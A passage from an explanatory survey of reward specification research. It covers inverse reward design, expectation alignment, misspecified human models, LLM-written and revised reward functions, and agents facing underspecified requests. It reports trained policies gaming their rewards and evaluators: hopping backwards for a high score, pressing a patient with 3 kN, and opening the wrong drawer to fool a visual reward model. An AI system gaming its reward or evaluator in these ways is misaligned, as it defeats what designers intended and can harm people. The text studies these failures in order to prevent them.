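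The robot's straight route now crosses three cells of dirt and one of lava, while a detour crosses six cells of dirt.

| Route | A | B | C | D | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −4 | −13 | +5 | −4 | −4 | −13 |
| Detour | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally goes straight through the lava. So does a robot that maximises the average reward across the possibilities, because the good and bad ones cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore make the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. This caution also makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including, in their example, a giant pot of gold.

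The worst case also depends on which behaviour scores zero under each candidate, though this makes no difference to an ordinary reward-maximiser. Suppose we score both routes relative to the straight one. The straight route then gets 0 under every candidate, while the detour gets −2, +7, −11 and −2. The detour's worst case is now −11, so the same cautious robot takes the straight route and walks into the lava. The researchers therefore had to choose a reference point, and tried several. Scoring the average behaviour from training as zero worked best, probably because their test maps resembled the training maps.

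### Experiments in Lavaland

The researchers tested the method on simulated grids called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a sensor that identified each terrain, and inverse reward design with cautious planning reliably kept it off the lava.

A second version tested reward hacking. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, so a reward based on either would have produced the same behaviour. In the test, one sensor read some cells as the target and the other read them as grass. A robot that followed the written reward literally could head for these cells, but the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

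In the hardest versions, the robot had no label for lava. It saw each cell as 50 numbers, and the researchers fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells. The cautious robot still avoided lava about as well as before. Every method did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier was quite likely to mistake at least one lava cell for a target.

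These results are encouraging but narrow. The researchers supplied the written rewards themselves, choosing them at random in the simpler versions, so the experiments don't test whether real designers make the kind of errors the formula assumes. The method also needs one of its candidate rewards to be close to the true reward. For instance, if the robot described terrain by its colour values, a weighted sum of those values probably wouldn't capture what the designer wanted. Computing Z(w) also requires solving a separate planning problem for each reward in the sum, which limits how complex the environment can be.

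### Showing designers where their reward may fail

Rewards written for several environments provide more evidence of what the designer meant than a reward written for one. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then combines them with the same kind of inference. Designers took 25.7% less time this way than when they wrote one reward for all the environments, and planning with the combined result led to 43.6% less regret.

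The robot can also choose the next environment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) proposes a way to do this before the robot is in use, so that the designer doesn't have to discover failures by trial and error. After each revision of the reward, the robot updates its posterior, looks through a sample of possible environments, and shows the designer the one where the designer's answer should most reduce the robot's uncertainty.

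In the lava example, another map of dirt and grass could only show whether D is the true reward. If the designer's next reward reliably reveals which route they prefer, such a map provides 0.25 bits of information on average, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The map with the lava distinguishes B from the other three candidates and provides 0.90 bits, so the robot shows the designer that one.

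He and Dragan tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, using a reward with six weighted terms. With simulated designers, their method recovered a good reward faster than showing random scenes or the most crowded ones. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy, such as a nearly empty road where the current reward still made the car crash.

They also ran a study with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who revised their rewards over four rounds with each method. The researchers counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions and leaving the road. Rewards revised using the scenes chosen for their information produced the fewest violations on average. Several of the scenes that experts rated as the worst failures contained no violation, though in some the car narrowly missed another vehicle. Searching only for violations would have missed these scenes.

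The method could find the lava map only if the simulator included lava, and a designer who never thought of lava might well have left it out.

### Asking which states matter

Mechergui and Sreedharan's Expectation Alignment algorithm is meant for designers with false beliefs about the environment. They object to inverse reward design because such a designer may have no single true reward to infer, as in the example of the two switches. Their algorithm therefore tries to infer which states the designer expects the robot to reach or avoid.

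It assumes that the written reward works in the environment as the designer imagines it. The designer therefore can't consider a state forbidden if some optimal policy in that imagined environment visits it, or essential if some optimal policy there skips it. Ruling out states on these grounds leaves a list of states the robot may have to avoid and a list of states it may have to reach.

The algorithm makes these lists with linear programming, a standard way to maximise a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. Its variables x(s, a) are the discounted number of times the robot expects to take action a in state s. They have to satisfy

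$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \delta(s, s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\, T(s',a',s)$$

where δ(s, s₀) is 1 if the run starts in s and 0 otherwise, and T(s′, a′, s) is the probability that action a′ leads from s′ to s. In words, visits to a state equal one if the run starts there, plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere. The total reward is the sum of x(s, a) times r(s, a), so the algorithm can require it to equal the best possible total, which restricts the search to optimal policies.

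To check whether the designer may want the robot to avoid a state, the algorithm maximises visits to it under that restriction. If the maximum is zero, the state goes on the first list. To check whether the designer may want the robot to reach the state, the algorithm instead requires zero visits to it. If no optimal policy meets that requirement, the state goes on the second list.

It then turns to the real environment and looks for a policy that respects both lists. Each state gets a variable d ≥ 0 that measures how far the policy falls short:

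$$\min \sum_i d_i \quad \text{with} \quad x(s_i) = d_i \ \text{(avoid)}, \qquad x(s_j) + d_j \ge \varepsilon \ \text{(reach)}$$

Here x(s) is the sum of x(s, a) over all actions. If every d can be zero, the robot has its policy. Otherwise it asks "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?" about the states where d is positive. Each answer either makes the requirement firm or removes it, and the algorithm tries again. The paper prints zero instead of ε, but every policy satisfies that version, so ε has to be a small positive number.

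In the switch example, the robot doesn't need to ask anything. Every policy that is optimal in the environment the designer imagined reaches the safe state and avoids the unsafe one. In the real environment, pressing the other switch achieves both, so the robot presses it. A conflict arises if, for example, the designer of the suitcase robot expects it to go through the kitchen, but the kitchen is locked and the only way to the desk is through a meeting room. The robot may then have to ask whether it must go through the kitchen and whether it must stay out of the meeting room.

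In tests on five kinds of grid with up to 144 cells, the algorithm asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average and took less than four minutes. An earlier method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within half an hour. The version of inverse reward design used for comparison violated between 0.9 and 6 of the designer's expectations on average, and the new algorithm violated none.

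That comparison is unfair to inverse reward design. To save time, the researchers left out its main step, the posterior over rewards. They gave positive points to every state on the "reach" list and negative points to every state on the "avoid" list, and this version couldn't ask questions. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the original method would have done. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because "reaching" a state means having some chance of reaching it, so a robot that delivers one suitcase in a hundred would satisfy it.

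The algorithm also has to be given the designer's exact false beliefs. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou et al., 2025) relaxes this requirement. In its example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum without knowing that the city has a metro. The tourist expects to cross the river and walk through the centre, and may want to, but doesn't mention it because it seems unavoidable. The method takes a set of beliefs the person might hold and finds the states that would be unavoidable if each were true. The robot asks about these states only when it can't visit them all. On most of the larger grids it needed about 3 questions, compared with about 12 when it asked about every such state. So far, only simulated people have answered the questions.

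### Targeting what a demonstration missed

People can also teach a robot by demonstration, but they tend to demonstrate some things more carefully than others. Someone showing a robot arm how to carry coffee might keep the mug well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it passes to a person. The robot may then confidently conclude that people don't mind hot coffee near them.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) builds on two earlier techniques for sorting a task's features into well taught, underspecified and irrelevant. One looks at how much each feature varied across the demonstrations, and the other asks a language model which features matter. The new method uses this sorting to correct the robot's beliefs before it asks any preference queries.

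The robot first summarises what it learned from the demonstrations as a normal distribution over the weights, with mean μ and covariance Σ. It then builds a new prior:

$$P(w) \propto \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(w - \tilde\mu)^{\top} \tilde\Lambda\, (w - \tilde\mu)\right)$$

Λ̃ is the precision, the inverse of the covariance, so a larger value means a firmer belief. The robot sets each block separately:

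| Features | Mean | Precision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well taught | As learned | As learned | Keeps what the demonstrations taught |
| Underspecified | 0 | 0 | Makes every possible weight equally probable |
| Irrelevant | 0 | λ = c × τ | Holds the weight near zero |

Here τ is the median precision of the well-taught features, and c is the share of the language model's ten answers that label the feature irrelevant. If τ is 25 and eight answers label it irrelevant, c is 0.8 and λ is 20, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.22. The weight vector can have a length of at most 1, so the flat prior covers a finite region.

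A robot needs to ask fewer questions if it first discards a wrong belief. Suppose a person minds the coffee, but careless demonstrations have left the robot 95% sure that they don't. Each answer they give is three times as probable if they mind as if they don't. After three such answers, the robot is only 59% sure that they mind. If it had started from even odds, it would be 96% sure.

Because the robot is now most uncertain about the underspecified features, choosing the most informative query automatically produces pairs of trajectories that differ in those features. The robot also tells the person what it is unsure about and asks them to focus on that. It adjusts the Bradley–Terry model to match, multiplying each feature's contribution by an attention value:

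$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\sum_l \beta_l w_l (\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B))}}$$

The value β_l is positive for the features the robot mentioned and zero for the rest. If the robot asks only about the distance to the person, it no longer treats the answer as evidence about the laptop.

Merker and colleagues simulated two tasks, carrying coffee and carrying a sharp utensil past a stove, and tested every case in which one or two features were underspecified. They scored each method by the true reward of the 20 trajectories it ranked highest. Compared with standard preference queries, the new prior improved this score by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in the utensil task, when the demonstrations left both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at that person underspecified.

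The explanations had mixed effects in simulation. When only one feature was underspecified, they helped at first, but the score then declined. Answers about a single feature don't show how to balance it against the others. Because the length of the weight vector is limited, increasing the weight on that feature also shrinks the others.

Twelve people then took part in a user study of the coffee task. Each answered ten queries in each of two tasks under four conditions, which combined the old or new prior with the presence or absence of an explanation. The new prior and the explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, by about the same amount, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. Explanations alone had not helped in simulation, possibly because the simulated people could weigh every feature at once, which real people find hard. Explanations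 also lowered participants' workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale.

The study tested only part of the method. A program supplied the flawed demonstrations, and the robot always had the correct underspecified feature. In practice the robot can misidentify which features are underspecified, and in simulation, erasing a correctly learned weight put it at a disadvantage at the start. The researchers also told participants what the robot should care about, so the study measured how well the robot recovered those instructions rather than the participants' own wishes. Although explanations made the queries easier, participants didn't clearly prefer having them. One liked balancing the features without guidance, and another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature.

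### Errors in the model of the person

All these methods need a model of how people turn what they want into rewards, demonstrations or answers, and that model can also be misspecified. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies one such error, where the robot is wrong about the options a person had. In the paper's example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they didn't notice the cheaper ones beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

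The same error can affect inverse reward design. In the lava example, the robot gave a probability of 4% to D, the reward under which grass is fine, because a designer who didn't mind grass would probably have written D. But suppose the designer's software offered only A, B and C. All three lead to the dirt route, so the designer would write A a third of the time whatever they wanted, and D should have kept its original 25%.

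The error can also reverse the robot's conclusion. Suppose a person can demonstrate only two routes, one with 10 cells including 3 of lava, and one with 12 cells including 4 of lava. They choose the first because it is shorter and has less lava. If the robot assumes the alternative was a five-cell route with no lava, it will infer that the person prefers longer routes and likes lava.

Freedman and colleagues simulated five kinds of mismatch between the real options and the assumed ones. The median regret was zero for every kind, so the typical case did no harm. The most harmful kind was the one in the example above, where the best option is one the robot wrongly assumes the person had, and the person had options the robot doesn't know about. Its average regret was 2.06 and its worst case 24.7, while the two most similar kinds averaged 0.23 and about zero. The researchers suggest that robots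 should err on the side of assuming too many options, which makes this kind of mismatch less likely. But assuming too many can also mislead the robot, as in the example of the designer whose software lacks D.

People also have biases that a simple formula doesn't capture. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than irrationality itself. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't consider a larger one further away. A robot that models this short-sightedness can allow for it, but one that models the person as having considered both rewards will infer that they value the two about equally.

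No model of human behaviour will ever be perfect, so it matters a lot whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove a result in each direction. The first is that when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. The proof constructs a person whose behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions the robot observed, which is unlikely to occur by accident.

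The more hopeful result assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to what a person wants. Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes someone choose it over vanilla, raising it further never makes them switch back. Then

$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{error in the model of the person}$$

where c depends on how strongly behaviour responds to the reward, and the model's error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the true ones. Halving the model's error halves the bound. In simulations with several biases, and in tests with real demonstrations, small errors in the model didn't cause large errors in the reward.

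This reply is useful but incomplete. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem where the smoothness assumption fails. They also measure the error in the reward's parameters, and note that in some environments a small error in these parameters would lead to very bad behaviour. Their analysis also assumes that the data would identify a single reward if the model were right.

Data about a person's behaviour often don't identify a single reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much ambiguity remains under the standard models of behaviour, and exactly which errors each model tolerates. Learning the model of the person from the same data doesn't remove the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that a program which learns the reward and the model together, and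 prefers simple explanations, will always have degenerate solutions available. For example, someone who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its opposite.

One response is to accept the ambiguity and measure how much it matters for the decision. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, keep every reward that fits the evidence and choose the action with the smallest worst-case loss. For planning, the loss is regret, which is how much worse a route is than the best route under the same reward, so it no longer matters where zero is set on the reward scale.

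Applied to A, B and C in the lava example, the rule favors walking through the lava if the robot must pick one of the two routes. Going straight could lose 7 points, if lava is terrible, while the detour could lose 11, if lava is wonderful. Either route could therefore lose at least 7 points, and Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more evidence when this figure is too high. If the designer confirms that lava isn't wonderful, that rules out C. The detour can then lose at most 2 points, so the robot takes it.

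This protects the designer only if the true reward is still among the candidates, and a wrong model of the person can eliminate it. Dragan (2024), who has worked on many of these methods, made the same distinction in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. Keeping a full range of possible rewards protects against features that merely happened to occur together in training, but systematically biased feedback still leads to wrong conclusions.

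Dragan also said that the worry had changed. In 2015, it was that a robot told to clean a room might knock down a house of cards because it couldn't infer that people would want it left standing. By 2024, a language model could easily make that inference, but developers had no reliable way to build it into the objective. Asking the model was promising, but its answer to a moral question could flip when the wording changed.

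## Reward functions written and revised by language models

One way to get a language model's common sense into an objective is to have the model write the reward function. EARS and direct prompting stop once the reward is written. Iterative reward design also trains agents on the reward, examines what they do and has the model revise the code. This automates the trial and error that most human designers rely on. (Despite the similar name, it is a different method from inverse reward design.)

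### One round of the loop

The best-known system of this kind is Eureka (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which is built on the language model GPT-4. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which introduces a benchmark called BIRD, follows one round of a real Eureka run in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button.

1. The language model reads a description of the task and information about the simulator, and writes eight candidate reward functions as short Python programs. It doesn't see the reward that comes with the simulator.
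2. The system screens the programs for errors. All eight pass.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each candidate for a million steps.
4. The system measures how often each policy succeeds. The best manages 89% of attempts and the worst 0%.
5. Eureka keeps the reward behind the best policy and tells the model how each of its terms, such as reaching for the button and pressing it, changed during training. The model writes a revised version, and the next round begins.

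Writing several candidates at once helps because their results range from 0% to 89%. If each of the eight had a 70% chance of being useless, independently of the others, all would be useless only 6% of the time.

In symbols, the loop looks for

$$R^* = \arg\max_R \ \mathbb{E}\big[F(\mathcal{A}(R))\big]$$

where 𝒜(R) is the policy that training produces from the reward function R, and F is the score that policy receives. The designer no longer writes R but still has to supply F. This is often easier, because no agent has to learn from F. "The button is pressed" would be a poor reward for an agent that starts out moving at random, but it works well for comparing trained policies.

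Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated robot tasks and report that its rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of them. In the detailed results, Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 tasks, which is also 83%, so the figure seems to include ties. When the model was given only the task score, without feedback on individual reward terms, results on one group of tasks fell by 28.6% on average.

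On the tasks Ma and colleagues tried, Eureka also did better when it started from a human-written reward, even a bad one. They suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them, which fits the experts' mistakes in the Hungry Thirsty study. But Eureka trains every candidate with one algorithm and one group of settings, so it can still pick a reward that works only with those, which was another problem in that study.

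### Common faults in the first draft

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines rewards that a language model wrote in one attempt, mostly for small grid worlds where an agent might have to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One recurring fault was reward flooding, in which bonuses for progress pile up without the agent finishing the task, as with the ten-point bonus for picking up the suitcase. The other was misunderstanding the simulator's code. These first drafts could make agents less successful. In one world with lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time with the plain success reward and 38% with the model's additions, although results varied a lot between runs.

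The researchers then trained agents briefly on each draft and looked for warning signs, such as a high average reward with a success rate below 20%, which suggests flooding. They passed the diagnosis to the model, which could revise its code up to three times. In one of the harder worlds, the success rate rose from 31% to 87%.

Much of this gain seems to come from telling the model in advance which mistakes are common. The researchers compared revision with a one-shot prompt that included the same warnings, using three models on two tasks, and none of the six differences was statistically reliable. Including a list of known mistakes in the prompt is therefore an easy first step. The flooding check also raised false alarms on running tasks, where agents earn reward all the time and there is no clear moment of success.

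### What the BIRD comparison found

Researchers have proposed many variations on Eureka, usually testing each with its own models, tasks and training budget. BIRD expresses 14 methods as settings of one shared program, so that two methods can differ in a single choice. It compares six of them on 21 simulated tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and each search trained 40 policies, except for one method that trained four. REvolve, which evolves several groups of rewards side by side, did best overall. The other methods' results were mostly too similar to rank.

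They also switched on 30 design choices one at a time, in up to three methods and on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

| Choice | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Peak checkpoint | Evaluates the version of the policy that earned most under its own reward, which may not be the last one |
| Summarised feedback | Gives the model a summary of the evaluation |
| Task success as the score | Ranks candidates by whether the agent did the task |
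| Four-turn history | Lets the model see four turns of its earlier work |

If none of the 30 choices had any effect, 95% confidence intervals would still show about 0.75 apparent improvements on average. So one of the four improvements may be due to chance, but probably not all of them. Many of the other 26 choices had uncertain effects, so they may still help in some settings.

The researchers then built two simple methods, ERA-U and ERA-S. They started from RDA, which judges behaviour from images, and tried 24 configurations on four tasks. This led to ERA-U, which makes five changes to RDA. For instance, the model describes its design before writing the code, and the current best reward is replaced only when another beats it. ERA-S is identical except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward. ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second across all 21 tasks, and they still did when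 the researchers excluded the tasks used in development.

This is good evidence that simple choices can work well, but the lead may not be as large under other conditions. The researchers developed the recipes under the same conditions as the final comparison, while REvolve and Eureka ran with half as many candidates per round as in their original papers. No method was best on every task, and ERA-S had the highest average on nine of the 20 tasks where the methods differed.

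Revising the reward generally didn't bring it closer to the benchmark's own reward. The researchers measured the distance between the two in a way that ignores potential-based shaping. Across 40 combinations of method and robot-arm task, the reward moved significantly closer in one and further away in ten. Closeness also barely predicted success. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a reward that works well for training can look quite unlike the aim it serves. But it means that only the score F, not the final reward code, can be read as a statement of what the designer wanted in this loop.

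### Whether a higher score means a better specification

To see whether high-scoring robots did what people would want, two of the BIRD paper's authors rated 257 video clips. They judged whether the robot had completed the task and, for most clips, how natural its behaviour was, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected the task to be done. Their completion ratings matched the benchmark scores well on simple robot-arm tasks but poorly on assistive and humanoid ones:

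| Tasks | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Robot arm: buttons, drawers, windows | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies: hopping, swimming, reaching | 0.57 |
| Assistive robot: feeding, scratching an itch, brushing teeth | 0.36 |
| Humanoid: walking, crawling | 0.26 |

The two weak correlations have different explanations. On the assistive tasks, the raters were more generous than the benchmark, partly because the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched the person, so the benchmark score may be more reliable there. On the humanoid tasks, the raters were much harsher than the benchmark, because it rewards posture and forward speed but not a recognisable walk or crawl.

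Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place, and these earned about as much. The fault therefore lies in the score rather than in a quirk of training. The score didn't measure how natural the movement looked, and high-scoring policies looked no stranger than low-scoring ones. Of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoid clips, 70 were the lowest possible.

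A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch also scored well, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN, roughly the weight of 300 kg and enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark already included a separate reward that represents human preferences, and the same policy did badly on it, but the search wasn't using that reward.

Two raters are too few to estimate the correlations precisely, and both knew the purpose of the study, although they didn't know which method had produced each clip. The backwards hopping and the 3 kN force don't depend on subjective judgment.

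Ma and colleagues had noticed a milder version of the problem in 2023. They showed 20 people videos of two running humanoids, one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward and the other with a reward revised in response to a person's written comments. A large majority preferred the second, even though it ran more slowly.

### Judging behaviour from images

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes RDA, which replaces the benchmark score with a vision-language model, a model that can interpret images as well as text. The model first divides a written instruction into subtasks. After each round of training, it scores each policy 0, 0.5 or 1 on every subtask, based on frames from the policy's runs, and explains each score. RDA keeps the reward function with the highest average score. The model then revises the subtask list, if necessary,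 and the reward code.

In one example, the instruction told a humanoid to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. One policy leaned its torso against the package and shoved. It got the package to the target, so a success rate would have revealed nothing wrong. RDA gave it 0.5 for the subtask "place both hands on the rear face of the box" and rewrote the reward so that forward movement counts only in proportion to

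$$\min(\text{left-hand contact},\ \text{right-hand contact})$$

If the left hand scores 0.8 and the right 0.1, the average is 0.45 but the minimum is 0.1, so relying on one hand now earns only a tenth of the reward for moving the package. Over several rounds, the policy's alignment with the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. Eureka reached 0.28, and its humanoid threw the package.

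Across four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 for alignment and Eureka averaged 0.47, although Eureka's success rate was slightly higher. On 12 shorter tabletop tasks, the two were close. When the researchers added RDA's components to Eureka one by one, image analysis made by far the biggest difference to alignment.

GPT-5 guided the search, and another vision-language model, GPT-4.1, produced these alignment ratings. Both models come from the same company, so they may well overlook the same things. The judge in the loop also receives the reward code and the value of each term at each step, as well as visual input. If a term measures contact badly, the judge may still take its value as evidence.

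The package example also shows how a model can overspecify a task. The instruction printed with it requires contact but doesn't mention hands; the model added the requirement to use them when it wrote the subtasks. Most people would probably approve, but leaning may be the better way to push a very heavy box, and the new reward rules it out.

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) also uses video feedback, and keeps a record of every earlier attempt so that the search can return to a promising one. Its example is a four-legged robot told to trot that instead pulls itself along with its front legs and drags its hind ones. Without the record, average alignment on three gaits fell from 3.98 to 2.80 out of 5. People preferred ROOT's robots to those of earlier methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, a modest advantage.

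### Adding wishes about how a task is done

A judge can only guess at preferences that the user hasn't stated. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) let the user state two kinds of preference. The first is about which subtask to do next. In a simulated rescue, for example, the agent should deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another. The second is about how to carry out a subtask, such as keeping away from danger zones while carrying supplies.

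A language model writes a separate reward for each kind:

$$r_H(o^-, s, o) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_L(s, o, a)$$

Here o is the current subtask, o⁻ the previous one, s the state and a the action. The high-level reward r_H can depend on what the agent did last, and the low-level reward r_L on what it is now trying to do. An ordinary "flat" reward depends only on s and a, so it can't favour a second delivery of the same type if the state doesn't record the previous delivery. The robot that was supposed to alternate between corridors had the same problem. Qian and colleagues prove that hierarchical rewards can express more than flat ones, but only when the state leaves such facts out.

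Results from their kitchen task suggest that the division helps even when a flat reward would be enough. The user wanted the agent to chop vegetables in a particular order, and the state contained everything needed to check the order. Of the rewards that let the agent finish the salad, 93% of the hierarchical ones produced the right order, compared with 10% of the flat ones. The language model could refer directly to "chop onion" in a hierarchical reward, but for a flat one it had to work out from coordinates what the agent was doing.

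Thirty people recruited online then watched videos of the agents and rated how well they followed the user's wishes, from 1 to 5. Hierarchical rewards averaged 4.64 in the rescue task and 4.47 for the chopping order, compared with 3.46 and 1.70 for flat rewards. The method needs a good deal of preparation, because someone has to supply the list of subtasks, a reward for the task itself and a description of the user's wishes. It reduces underspecification only for the wishes the user thinks to mention, and a patient who asks a robot to scratch an itch may not think to add "gently".

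### Faults that move to the evaluator

Iterative reward design mainly reduces misspecification in the reward code. If a reward function has a bad weight, or lets the agent collect reward by repeating a loop of actions, the resulting policy tends to fail the task. The reward function then scores low and is discarded, without anyone having to foresee the fault. An overspecified reward function is also discarded if its needless requirement makes the agent fail in the simulator. If the requirement does no harm there, the process does not select against it, and it may cause trouble when circumstances change.

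If the evaluator's score is underspecified, for example because it leaves out gait or force, the search can select a reward function that neglects them. A misspecified score also leads to worse selections, and when the evaluator is a vision-language model, so do its mistakes about what it sees. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics. It gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as asked, and 5 out of 5 to one still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it should have put the toy. In the ROOT study, a panel of three models gave one robot's trot 3.94 out of 5, although the trot's measured accuracy, which combines staying upright, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, was 0%.

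Such errors do more damage when an agent trains directly on the model's judgments. In one test in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the reward from a vision-language model rose during training, but the agent never succeeded at the task. Checking the success rate easily reveals that failure. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious one in *CriticHack*. They trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from a visual reward model called Robometer. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the share of runs in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's measure of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6, which is within the margin of error.

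Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. It scored a successful run above a failed one 85% of the time, because most failures achieve little and are easy to recognise. It scored a success above a wrong-drawer run only 54% of the time. That is enough to cause the problem. In a common form of training that keeps the new policy close to the old one, the best policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to

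$$p\, e^{s/\beta}$$

where p is the outcome's probability before training, s its score and β the strength of the pull towards the old policy. Suppose 20% of runs open the right drawer and score 0.8, 15% open the wrong one and score 0.75, and the rest achieve nothing and score 0.2. With β = 0.5, the right drawer rises to 38% and the wrong one to 26%. Both gain at the expense of the useless runs, even though the reward model prefers the right drawer.

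RDA uses the visual scores only to choose which reward function to keep, not to train its agents, so optimization exploits the judge's errors less. Picking the highest of 40 scores still favours policies that the judge overrates. The judge in the BIRD study was also least reliable on good policies, where its ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.23 for the human raters.

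Luo and colleagues' fix is to redraw the images before Robometer scores a run, so that every object not named in the instruction appears in its original position. Opening the wrong drawer then looks like doing nothing. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer runs by 1.9 points. The fix addresses only this kind of error, so it wouldn't lower the score of a robot that opened the right drawer with far too much force.

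## Requests, tests and rubrics for language models

Most people who tell an AI system what to do type a request to a language model and never write a reward function. Developers write the tests, rubrics and principles that shape the model's answers. A language model can often infer what a request leaves out. How much this helps depends on how often it infers correctly and whether it responds with a clarifying question when it can't.

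### Missing details in long tasks

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested both on long tasks, such as office work in a simulated company and repairs to large programs. They started with complete requests and had a language model find pieces of information to remove. The pieces were of four kinds:

| Missing information | Example | What the agent doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary" | What to summarise, and for whom |
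| Constraint | "List top customers" | Whether "top" refers to revenue or to number of orders |
| Input | "Use the latest dataset" | Which dataset, and where it is |
| Context | "Send the report to the team" | Which team, and whether to use email or chat |

Removing a phrase doesn't always matter, so the researchers ran agents several times on each altered request. They called the request outcome-critical if every run failed, divergent if the results varied and benign if the agents reliably filled the gap. They discarded requests that had turned into different but complete tasks, such as "find all users" when the original asked only for users aged 18 to 34. This left 285 altered requests.

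Five models then attempted these requests, with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user who knew the missing details. On 100 requests that involved choosing and using software tools, they solved the following shares in at least one of three attempts:

| Model | Complete request | Altered request | Altered, with questions allowed | Runs in which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
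| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The size of the drop depends on how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that the first three models in the table could solve from the complete request, and they made half of the altered requests outcome-critical. The table therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary requests fail. It is better evidence about the effect of asking questions, which recovered between 43% and 67% of the loss.

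Being able to ask questions helped less on other tasks, often because the models didn't ask any. On program repairs, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. On the office tasks, no model gained more than about seven points.

Each question also interrupts someone. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions over 300 runs and completed 16.7 percentage points more of the tasks' checkpoints than it did without questions. When they told it the user was waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The 142 additional questions added 8.9 points, so on average each added less than half as much as a question to the executive.

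Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be worse than deleting it. Agents given the vague phrase often confidently chose the wrong file, but they were more likely to notice that something was missing when the detail was deleted entirely. Someone who doesn't yet know a detail should therefore probably say so instead of using a general word.

### Incomplete research questions

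A failed program repair is easy to notice, but a reader may miss that a well-written report answers a slightly different question from the one asked. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied deep research agents, which search through many documents and write long reports with citations.

One study collected questions from three junior researchers over two weeks to learn what people leave out. When an answer was unsatisfactory, the researchers rewrote the question and asked again. In 176 cases, the final question contained information that the original lacked. The rewrites added scope, such as a place, period or population, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

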